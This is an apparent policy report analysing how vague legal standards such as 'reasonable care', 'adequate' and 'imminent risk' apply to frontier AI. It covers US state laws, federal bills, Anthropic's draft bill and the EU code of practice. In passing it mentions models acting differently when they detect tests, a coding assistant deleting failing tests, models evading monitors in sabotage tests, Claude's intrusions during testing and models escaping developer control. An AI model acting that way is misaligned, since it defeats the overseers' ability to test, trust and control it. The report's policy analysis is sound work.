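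A disaster would help settle which expert is right. Suppose a juror initially gives the 1-in-1,000,000 estimate a 90% chance of being right and the 1-in-1,000 estimate a 10% chance. A disaster is a thousand times more probable on the second estimate, so after one has happened the juror should be about 99% sure of the higher figure. But the legal question is what a prudent developer would have believed before the release, and people find it hard to set aside an outcome they know about. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told others that a flood had happened and asked whether the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. About a quarter of the first group wanted the precaution, while more than half of the second group found negligence. A certifier decides before anything has gone wrong,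 so it avoids this bias, but it also has to choose between the experts without the most informative evidence, which is whether a disaster happens.

### Industry custom

Defendants often reply that they did what everybody else in the business does. Hand had dealt with that defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges north along the New Jersey coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings and other tugs had taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers, which few tug owners supplied at the time. Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a useful device and that "courts must in the end say what is required."

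Custom is still evidence of what is prudent, but it can be weak evidence when the industry has about five companies. If none of them checks whether its models behave differently when their inputs look like a test, then under *The T.J. Hooper* none can excuse itself by pointing out that the others don't check either. A court would have to decide whether the check was worth its cost, which depends on the disputed probability. Custom in a small industry can also become stricter quickly. If the six companies that promised the White House to hire outside auditors all do so, a seventh that refuses may struggle to convince a jury that it was prudent.

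### From "assurance" to "care" in California

California's SB 1047 began with the phrase "reasonable assurance", which is closer to the nuclear wording. The version in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), required a developer to have a safety protocol that provided reasonable assurance that it would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill's only definition of reasonable assurance was that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". A requirement of either 60% or 99% confidence would have fitted that definition.

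The June version would also have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited private auditor before releasing a model. The committee denied that this was a "state-sponsored licensing regime", although the requirement would have kept uncertified models off the market.

In August Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Writing on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave unexpectedly, that developers cannot foresee every harm, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law. A developer that had taken every sensible precaution and was still unsure whether its model was dangerous could not honestly have given reasonable assurance, but it could have shown reasonable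 care.

The final text is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It referred to a developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model "that poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". It also listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had met this duty:

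- the quality of its safety protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- whether the protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with comparably powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks

All four were "relevant but not conclusive", so matching its competitors would have helped a developer's case but not guaranteed a win, much as in *The T.J. Hooper*.

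A separate clause banned release "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Compliance depended on the risk the model posed, so even a careful developer could have violated the clause. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide in support of the bill, defined an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which gives developers little more guidance than the term itself.

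By then, the bill no longer required an auditor's certificate. A developer would have had to hire an auditor every year and send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days after releasing a model, but it would not have needed anyone's permission. Fines would have applied only to violations that harmed people or property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the maximum fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, on top of any damages. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Anthropic requested the restriction to actual or imminent harm, and says that the attorney general could no longer have sued over negligent safety practices alone. That slightly overstates the change, because the bill listed court orders separately from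 fines and did not make them conditional on actual or imminent harm. Calvin expected such orders to be hard to get but possible when truly necessary.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted regulation to rest on more evidence about where the technology was heading. His main objection was to the bill's bright-line threshold of computation and cost. He did not mention reasonable care, so the veto is poor evidence that vague wording defeated the bill.

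### New York's ban and the turn to disclosure

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 without a duty of reasonable care. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) instead barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from certain causes. It was stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because its fines, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, did not depend on harm. The attorney general could have asked a court to decide whether a model that had hurt nobody was too risky to deploy.

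Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's newer law, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The New York State Legislature's amendment, also titled the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the whole article and left out the ban. A large developer must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. A developer that breaks its framework, or fails to publish or report what the law requires, can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one.

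The older wording survives in two places. In its findings, the legislature hopes that developers will take "due care", but this creates no duty. The framework must also describe how the developer handles "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy". The developer therefore decides what is adequate, and the public learns how it decides. Before operating in the state, a large developer must still pay a share of the regulator's costs and file a form, but the form only lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, which a clerk could check.

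Newsom signed California's newer law, SB 53, in September 2025. It mainly requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and New York's amendment uses the same words. That July, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* had presented the plan as a way to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

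These laws replaced an open standard with something closer to a bright-line rule that the developer writes for itself. A developer that promises 300 test scenarios and runs only 200 has broken the law, even though it ran more tests than a developer that complied by promising and running 100. A court can establish what the company promised and what it did without deciding how much risk is acceptable. The drawback is that a cautious company risks more liability than one that promises little, although both must cover the same topics.

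CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) compares these bills and concludes that the strictest versions failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. That fits the record. But legislators also dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and compulsory audits, neither of which was especially vague, so developers' dislike of strict duties probably explains the outcome better than their dislike of unclear ones.

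Negligence law still applies in New York, because the RAISE Act does not relieve developers of duties under other laws. The published frameworks could make negligence easier to prove, because an injured person's lawyer could show a jury what every large developer had promised to do and that the defendant did less.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's 2024 AI Act applied reasonable care to a different problem, discrimination in systems that help to decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. It required developers of these systems to "use reasonable care to protect consumers" from foreseeable risks of discrimination, and gave the companies that used the systems a similar duty. The act also created a "rebuttable presumption" that a company had used reasonable care if it complied with more specific requirements, among which the law firm Alston & Bird lists documentation, risk management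 programs and impact assessments. A company that met these requirements could expect to be treated as having used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise, much as a nuclear plant that met the regulations could expect a finding of adequate protection.

Colorado replaced its 2024 act before it took effect, so nobody found out how well the act worked, and no court had to decide what reasonable care meant under it. The legislature first postponed the act to 30 June 2026. Then, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026), the attorney general agreed after a federal lawsuit not to enforce it that summer. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which takes effect in January 2027. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) confirms that the replacement removed the duty of care and that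 the 2024 act will never take effect.

Another law firm, Shook, Hardy & Bacon, welcomed the end of "vague standards" in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), but companies have not escaped them. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Goodwin expects businesses to keep using governance standards to show reasonable care, because they can still face legal claims. The state's promise about enforcement is also vague. When businesses asked for more time, the attorney general's office offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained for the US Chamber of Commerce that the office had not defined these words and that the promise would not bind it. The legislature made companies' duties more specific, but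 the attorney general still had plenty of discretion over whom to pursue.

### Whether developers could know what was required

The California Chamber of Commerce made the most concrete version of the complaint about SB 1047. An early draft exempted a developer from most of the bill's duties if it could give reasonable assurance, before training, that its model would have no hazardous capabilities. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22" because the developer would have to train the model to find out. The Chamber was right about that exemption, which the Assembly committee removed. A duty of care largely avoids the problem, because a developer can take precautions before training without knowing how the model will turn out.

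Other critics said that developers would have to prove that every possible use of a model was safe. Brookings points out that the bill never required this, and that the text already made clear that full certainty was not required when Caltech researchers called such a standard "virtually impossible". After the August change, a critic quoted by SC Media asked of reasonable care, "Who evaluates this? A government board?" Under the final text, a court would decide after the attorney general sued. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi stressed that a fine required both a failure to take reasonable care and a resulting harm, though the text also allowed fines for imminent threats.

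The bill's defenders replied that developers already had to take reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, so the bill gave them more guidance than they would otherwise have had. Brookings added that "reasonable care" has hundreds of years of precedent, and expected the change from "assurance" to "care" to reduce rigor in safety and increase legal certainty.

This reply is only partly convincing. A court can learn from the precedents which question to ask, but they concern barges, railroad crossings and surgery, so it can't learn from them how many weeks of testing a frontier model needs. Ordinary negligence law also doesn't cover everything the bill covered. Courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, or for crimes that a third party committed with the defendant's product. If a hacker used a model to do $500 million of financial damage, the victims might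 have no good claim against the developer. The bill would have given the attorney general a claim in that case, so it did more than restate existing duties. That is a reason to support the bill, but it weakens the argument that developers had nothing new to worry about.

The defenders' better argument is that what counts as reasonable care changes with the facts. In 2024, a legislature that listed compulsory tests would probably have left out evaluation awareness. Now that new models so often identify a situation as a possible test, a prudent developer would take this into account, so the duty has become stricter without any amendment.

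*Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) showed that uncertainty about a duty can also lead people to take more care or less. A developer that is slightly unsure what a court will require may take a little extra care to be safe. One that thinks a court might hold it liable or excuse it whatever it does gains less from each additional precaution and may take too few. SB 1047's list of considerations would have reduced the uncertainty a little, mainly by letting a developer compare its protocol with its competitors'.

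### The same words before any harm

Relying on lawsuits after harm occurs works badly when the harm is a catastrophe. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that lawsuits work well when companies know more about their risks than the government does, and badly when a company could not pay for the harm or might never be sued. Frontier developers fit both descriptions. If the $20 million precaution from the earlier example would eliminate a 1-in-1,000 chance of $100 billion in damage, the Hand formula requires it, because the expected damage is $100 million. But a developer worth $5 billion can lose no more than that, so the precaution reduces its own expected losses by only $5 million, which gives it a financial reason to skip the precaution.

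US Senate negotiators have considered combining a duty of care with government power to block AI models before release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a September Reuters report on talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

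An official who applied "reasonable care" or "unreasonable risk" to a model before release would be using terms from negligence cases without most of what makes them workable there.

An accident narrows the question of whether someone took reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the court had to decide only whether radios would have kept two tugs in harbor on a particular night, and whether their owners should have supplied them. An official with no injury to examine has to consider what harms a model might do and what precautions its developer might have taken, and decide when the list is long enough.

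Juries also spread the power to decide, because one jury's leniency does not bind the next. Suppose that one in five possible decision-makers would be very lenient in close cases. If ten separate juries each decided one such case, the chance that all ten were lenient would be about 1 in 10 million. If a single official decided all ten, the chance would be 1 in 5. A certifier's view of reasonable risk applies to every frontier model until somebody replaces the certifier.

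In a lawsuit, the injured person has a strong reason to find the precaution the defendant skipped, and can demand internal documents and hire experts to explain them. A developer asking for permission faces no such opponent, because people do not yet know whether its model will hurt them. Outsiders have a role only if the legislature gives them one, as nuclear law did for the unions that fought the reactor near Detroit.

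The court challenge in the Senate plan would bring back a judge and two opposing sides, though perhaps only when the government blocks a model. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), US courts have presumed that they may not review an agency's decision not to use its enforcement powers. Unless the final text provided otherwise, a developer could challenge a block in court, but people who feared a model probably could not challenge the government's failure to block it.

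## Who gives the adequacy test its content in current AI proposals

None of the federal proposals to approve or block frontier models is law. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Lawmakers released the two strictest proposals only in the first days of December. The proposals differ less in how safe a model has to be than in who decides that and who can overrule the decision.

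### Benefits against risk in the FRONTIER Act

The most fully developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte's promise that the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". The bill's central test is whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined as mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk".

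Unlike the Atomic Energy Act, the bill defines its adequacy test. The definition settles two of the seven questions that "adequately aligned" leaves open, by counting a model's benefits in its favor and only catastrophic harms against it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A coding assistant that deletes failing tests to please its users could be badly aligned and still pass.

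The definition leaves a great deal to whoever does the weighing. Suppose that a model will bring $50 billion of benefits a year and has a 1% annual chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage is

1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

so the benefits outweigh the risk, and would still do so if the chance of disaster were 4%. But if a safer model already on the market provides nine-tenths of the same benefits, releasing the new one adds only $5 billion, and it fails. The bill does not specify a baseline, so either calculation is a fair reading.

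The test can also excuse a developer that skips cheap precautions. A $100 million safeguard that halved the chance of the disaster would save $5 billion in expected damage, so a developer that omitted it would be negligent under the Hand formula. Yet if the assessor counts the full $50 billion of benefits, the model passes without the safeguard. Unlike the Hand formula, which weighs one precaution at a time, the bill's definition compares total risk with total benefit, so it allows a more useful model to be more dangerous.

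Other assumptions make the test almost impossible to pass. Suppose the assessor thinks that losing control of a model could kill all 8 billion people, and values each life at $10 million, somewhat less than US agencies have typically used. The loss would be $80 quadrillion, so even a one-in-a-million annual chance of it is an expected loss of $80 billion a year, which is more than the benefits. Showing that the chance is lower would take millions of independent tests. The assessor could avoid this conclusion by deciding that a one-in-a-million risk is not "material", a word the bill doesn't define.

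### How the decision reaches a private verifier

Congress would not choose between these readings. The bill passes the choice to an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess developers, in several steps:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes regulations for licensing IVOs.
2. An organization that wants a license submits a plan with the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use.
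3. The Under Secretary licenses it after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of mitigation.
4. Each of the largest developers hires a licensed IVO.
5. At least every six months, the IVO reports on whether the developer's safety measures are adequate and recommends corrections.
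6. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate.

The Under Secretary decides whether the plan is "adequate", and the IVO decides whether the developer's measures are adequate and whether its promised corrections are. All three decisions use the same definition, which itself contains the word "adequate".

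The test would probably get most of its content through licensing. An applicant's plan might include wording A from the earlier example, a limit of 1 unauthorized action in 1,000 prescribed scenarios. Once the Under Secretary approved the plan, that limit would in practice be the test for every developer that hired this IVO. Another IVO might get a license with a limit of 5 in 1,000, or with a panel of experts and no number. Private organizations would turn one open standard into several bright-line rules in force at once. The bill does not require anyone to publish the plans, although each IVO's reports must describe its methods.

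Supporters see this variety as an advantage. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI moves too fast for anyone to write perfect rules and freeze them in place. He prefers "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Freedman has a good point about speed, since an IVO could replace a stale benchmark without waiting for Congress. The accountability is more doubtful. A lax IVO could easily go years without a catastrophe, and if one happened, the bill would shield the IVO from lawsuits unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

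The Under Secretary could take back much of the IVOs' power. The regulations must include minimum requirements for assessments, and an ambitious official might use these to set a baseline or a numerical limit on risk. But the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan) describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow", which would help a developer argue that a numerical limit exceeded it. A cautious official could satisfy the bill with regulations that settled none of the questions about benefits and baselines.

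The Under Secretary can also correct an IVO afterwards, by ordering a new assessment to check its findings or by revoking its license. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if models that the IVO verified turn out not to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer ignored. An IVO that counted the full $50 billion of benefits could therefore lose its license because the Under Secretary thought it should have counted only $5 billion. Courts would seldom review these judgments. An organization that was refused a license could probably sue, but the bill gives neither developers nor the public a way to appeal an IVO's opinion.

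### Failing without a penalty

A developer can fail this test and still release its model and keep selling it. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for developers that don't hire an IVO, withhold records from it or skip the required reports, but none for failing to achieve acceptable mitigation. A developer whose IVO finds its safety measures inadequate has to respond in writing, report to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the assessment. The IVO is therefore more an assessor than a certifier. Its opinion could still hurt the developer, because customers, insurers and the lawyers of anyone the model later injured would read it.

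The Under Secretary might use the licensing regulations to add the missing obligation for developers to fix what an IVO finds. Those regulations have to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But that phrase appears in a list of rules for overseeing IVOs, so a developer could argue that it applies only to IVOs.

Many frontier developers would never need an IVO, because the requirement covers only companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion of revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A laboratory that spent $30 billion on research and sold nothing would fall outside it, however capable its models were. Covered companies could wait until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with room for clients. The IVO would then have up to six months to report, so the first assessment might arrive two years after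 enactment.

### The emergency test

The power to stop a model comes from a separate part of the bill, which uses a different test. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk".

"Imminent" ordinarily describes a disaster that is about to happen, but the definition applies the word to the risk of one. If there is a material chance that a model will kill 50 people at some point in the next ten years, that risk is arguably "present" today. On this literal reading, the Secretary could suspend any model that carries a catastrophic risk, even one whose benefits far outweigh it, because the emergency test does not include benefits. A court might well reject this reading because it makes the word "imminent" almost redundant. The Secretary would still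 interpret the word first, and would not need the agreement of the Under Secretary, the department's specialist.

The bill limits how long a mistaken order can last. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order expires within 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary, or an officer appointed by the Secretary, then has 30 days to decide whether "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and each 90-day renewal requires a new finding by the Secretary. A stoppage could therefore last 135 days before the first renewal. Even 45 days is a long time for a company like Anthropic, which released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 about seven weeks apart.

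Except for constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The federal trial court in Washington could then set aside the final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and the order would normally stay in force during the case. The developer's best argument might be about the meaning of "imminent", since judges now interpret ambiguous statutes for themselves. It would find it harder to dispute the Secretary's estimate of the risk.

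The bill also gives the Secretary an odd incentive to leave the test unwritten. The finding behind a final order has to include a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for judging these risks, and the assessment must apply those methods.

No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. That would rule out some improvised measures, like the export controls on Fable 5. But this limit on officials depends on the reason they give, so an official who cited a serious danger that was not yet imminent might be able to avoid the procedure.

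### What the revised FRONTIER Act changed

The benefit test goes back to a June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in which Trahan and Obernolte had already defined the same phrase. That draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill had no such time limit and barred states from giving developers new duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports.

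Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it. The revised version still relies on IVOs and has no binding federal safety standards. Without the override, a state legislature could write a stricter or clearer test than the federal one. Developers might then face several definitions of adequacy, and the strictest would matter most to any company that wanted to release one model nationwide.

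### Standards written by the government

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government itself would define what counts as adequate. The bill's sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says the bill gives companies "clear rules".

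Most of those rules don't exist yet. According to Hashim and colleagues, models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Officials could publish measurable limits before a developer finishes training its model, which would be close to a bright-line rule. But if they only require models to be "adequately controllable", the standard will be as vague in the regulations as it was in the statute, and easier to amend.

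The draft would do more to reduce the certifier's lack of information by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal use and release. In the earlier example based on Aghion and Tirole's model, if on-site evaluators raised the share of requests that the certifier understood from 20% to 60%, the share that the developer really decided would fall from 72% to 36%.

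This would take a lot of capable staff. In comments on a different federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) discusses the same choice between private assessors and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry started from scratch. But it warns that a requirement to pass review before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases.

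The SAFE draft also covers scaling directly. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision that would let CAISI make companies "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. A limit on inputs, such as the computing power used in training, could be a bright-line rule, because an inspector could check it without forming an opinion about alignment. A limit on capabilities would require agreement on how to measure them. On the quoted wording, companies specify the bounds, so how strict the bounds are depends largely on whether CAISI can reject one as too loose.

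CAISI could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. "Meaningful" is an open standard. Suppose that in an eight-hour day, one engineer approves 10,000 changes that AI systems propose to a company's code, or about one every three seconds. A human has approved every change, but an official might reasonably find that this oversight isn't meaningful. The official would then have to decide how much time per change is enough.

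Most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after enactment, but the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once. Jacobs describes it as a power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". For those 18 months, the Secretary would have to interpret such words without CAISI's standards in force, so the Secretary's discretion would be widest at the beginning.

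### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Three months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on IVOs to do the assessments. Unlike that act, it would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime.

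Requiring approval changes what happens when officials do nothing. If the evidence about a model is too ambiguous for the regulator to reach a decision, the developer can still release it under the July FRONTIER bill, because the government has to act to stop a release. Under MONITOR, the model stays on the developer's servers until an official approves it. The wording of the approval test matters much more than the wording of a test that an IVO applies in a report, because an official who is unsure what "safe enough" means would have to resolve that doubt before the public could use the model.

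The approval requirement applies at release, when the developer has already trained the model and its staff may have used it for months. A check on release alone would not have covered Claude's four intrusions, which happened during tests. The SAFE draft's testing before internal use would come closer to catching such problems, and so would the July FRONTIER bill's emergency orders, which extend to development and internal use.

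### A judge's decision in Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill's main test, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

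These figures are the same as the FRONTIER Act's, and both texts use the word "imminent". But under Anthropic's draft, a judge in Washington would decide, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explains, and the government would have to convince the court before it could stop anything. Under the July FRONTIER bill, the Secretary could stop a model first, and the developer would later have to convince a court that the final order was unreasonable or unlawful.

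That difference could decide a case in which nobody disputes the facts. Suppose everyone agrees that a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster within a year. If a Secretary called that risk imminent, a judge who was only checking for unreasonableness might let the order stand, while a judge who had to decide the question afresh might conclude that the risk is too unlikely to be imminent. The vagueness of "imminent" hurts whichever side has the burden of proof, which Anthropic's draft puts on the government.

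Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. The second criticism also partly applies to the July FRONTIER bill, because that bill would have closed off other routes too. A court has advantages as the decider. Judges are more independent of the White House than a cabinet secretary is, and they generally have to give reasons that later judges and developers can use. But they know less about AI than CAISI does, and a model can do a lot of harm while lawyers prepare for a hearing.

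An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company agreed to rewrite part of it after the criticism.

### The developer's own criteria in Europe

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not state how much risk is acceptable. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused.

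Under the code's chapter on safety and security, each developer writes its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The criteria must cover certain risks, including loss of control over a model, and must normally define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be one that the current model hasn't reached. The developer then applies its criteria with a safety margin, and commits not to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model whose risks it finds unacceptable.

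Two signatories could choose very different limits for the same danger. One might accept a model that evades its monitors in up to 10% of sabotage tests, while another might stop at 1%. Both limits are measurable. Each company chooses its own limit and would have to justify it to the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission can reject it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and demand that they restrict or withdraw a model.

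California and New York make developers comply with frameworks that the developers write themselves, and CSIS sees an emerging consensus around published frameworks of this kind. The EU goes further by letting the Commission ask whether a developer's own limit satisfies the law, as well as whether the developer obeyed it.

### The current American review

The US government now reviews frontier models before release, though no statute requires it. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews, according to Roll Call. The White House did not publish its testing framework, so developers' customers, researchers and the public have had no official text setting out what a model must do to pass.

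Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, which suggests that its "voluntary" reviews are less voluntary than the name implies. What happened to Fable 5 gives developers a strong reason to wait for the government's approval. This arrangement probably leaves officials more discretion than any of the bills would. A developer denied approval under a bill could at least argue in court over a word like "adequate", but outsiders cannot show that an official misapplied the current test, because they have never seen it.

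The table shows where each arrangement stood on 5 December 2026.

| Arrangement | What somebody has to decide | Who decides first | Who can overrule them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July), IVO assessment | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | IVO, using a plan the Under Secretary approved | Under Secretary | Bill, since revised |
| FRONTIER Act (July), emergency order | Whether a catastrophic risk is imminent | Secretary of Commerce | Federal court, once the order is final | Bill, since revised |
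| SAFE AI Act | What the safety standards are and whether a model meets them | Commerce Department, including CAISI | Presumably a federal court | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Whether to approve a release | Commerce regulator, relying on IVOs | Presumably a federal court | Bill |
| Anthropic's draft | Whether a catastrophic risk is imminent | Federal judge | Presumably an appeals court | Unintroduced draft |
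| EU code of practice | Whether systemic risk is acceptable | Developer | European Commission, then the EU's courts | Voluntary code under a law in force |
| Current US review | Unpublished | Federal officials | No clear route of appeal | Voluntary, no statute |

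## Why an undefined test can lead to automatic approval

Under any of these arrangements, whoever decides first could end up approving nearly every model. The certifier is under pressure to approve, and because the law doesn't specify how much alignment is adequate, almost any respectable evidence can count as enough. The certifier can therefore give in to the pressure without visibly breaking the law. Since nobody can show that it made a mistake, it can do the same next time, and approval may become routine.

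AI certifiers have no track record to check this argument against, but auditors, tax advisers and nuclear regulators have made similar decisions for decades. The evidence about them supports some parts of the argument much better than others.

### Pressure to approve

A developer waiting for approval loses sales every week and can complain about it. The people a bad approval would hurt usually don't know yet that it would hurt them. On the figures used earlier, even a lax certifier has a 90% chance of getting through ten approvals without a disaster, so certifiers usually face complaints only when they are strict.

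Staffing adds to the pressure to approve. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) points out that a credible government evaluator would have to hire people who have worked at frontier laboratories, because hardly anyone else has the expertise. Khan adds that the framework for federal legislation OpenAI proposed in June 2026 includes no safeguards against conflicts of interest. An employee who expects to return to a laboratory at several times the salary has a reason to avoid decisions that laboratories would dislike.

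A certifier may not notice the pressure, and could approve a weak application in good faith. Nelson (2002), in *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards*, reviews experiments in which auditors judged whether a client was likely to stay in business. Audit partners were more inclined to see the evidence as favorable when they had underpriced the first audit and needed to keep the client, or when they hoped to sell it other services. In a related experiment, audit managers tended to agree with a partner's preliminary view, especially if they heard it before they looked at the evidence.

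Certifiers also face pressure not to approve models, because a certifier that approved one shortly before it caused a disaster would be in serious trouble. The argument that an undefined test leads to automatic approval holds only if the pressure to approve is usually stronger, which is plausible but not inevitable.

### What auditors do with a vague phrase

Managers often want their company's accounts to look better than a cautious accountant would make them. Researchers call this aggressive reporting, and the auditor has to decide whether to allow it. The client pays the auditor and can hire another one, so the auditor is in much the same position as a certifier under pressure.

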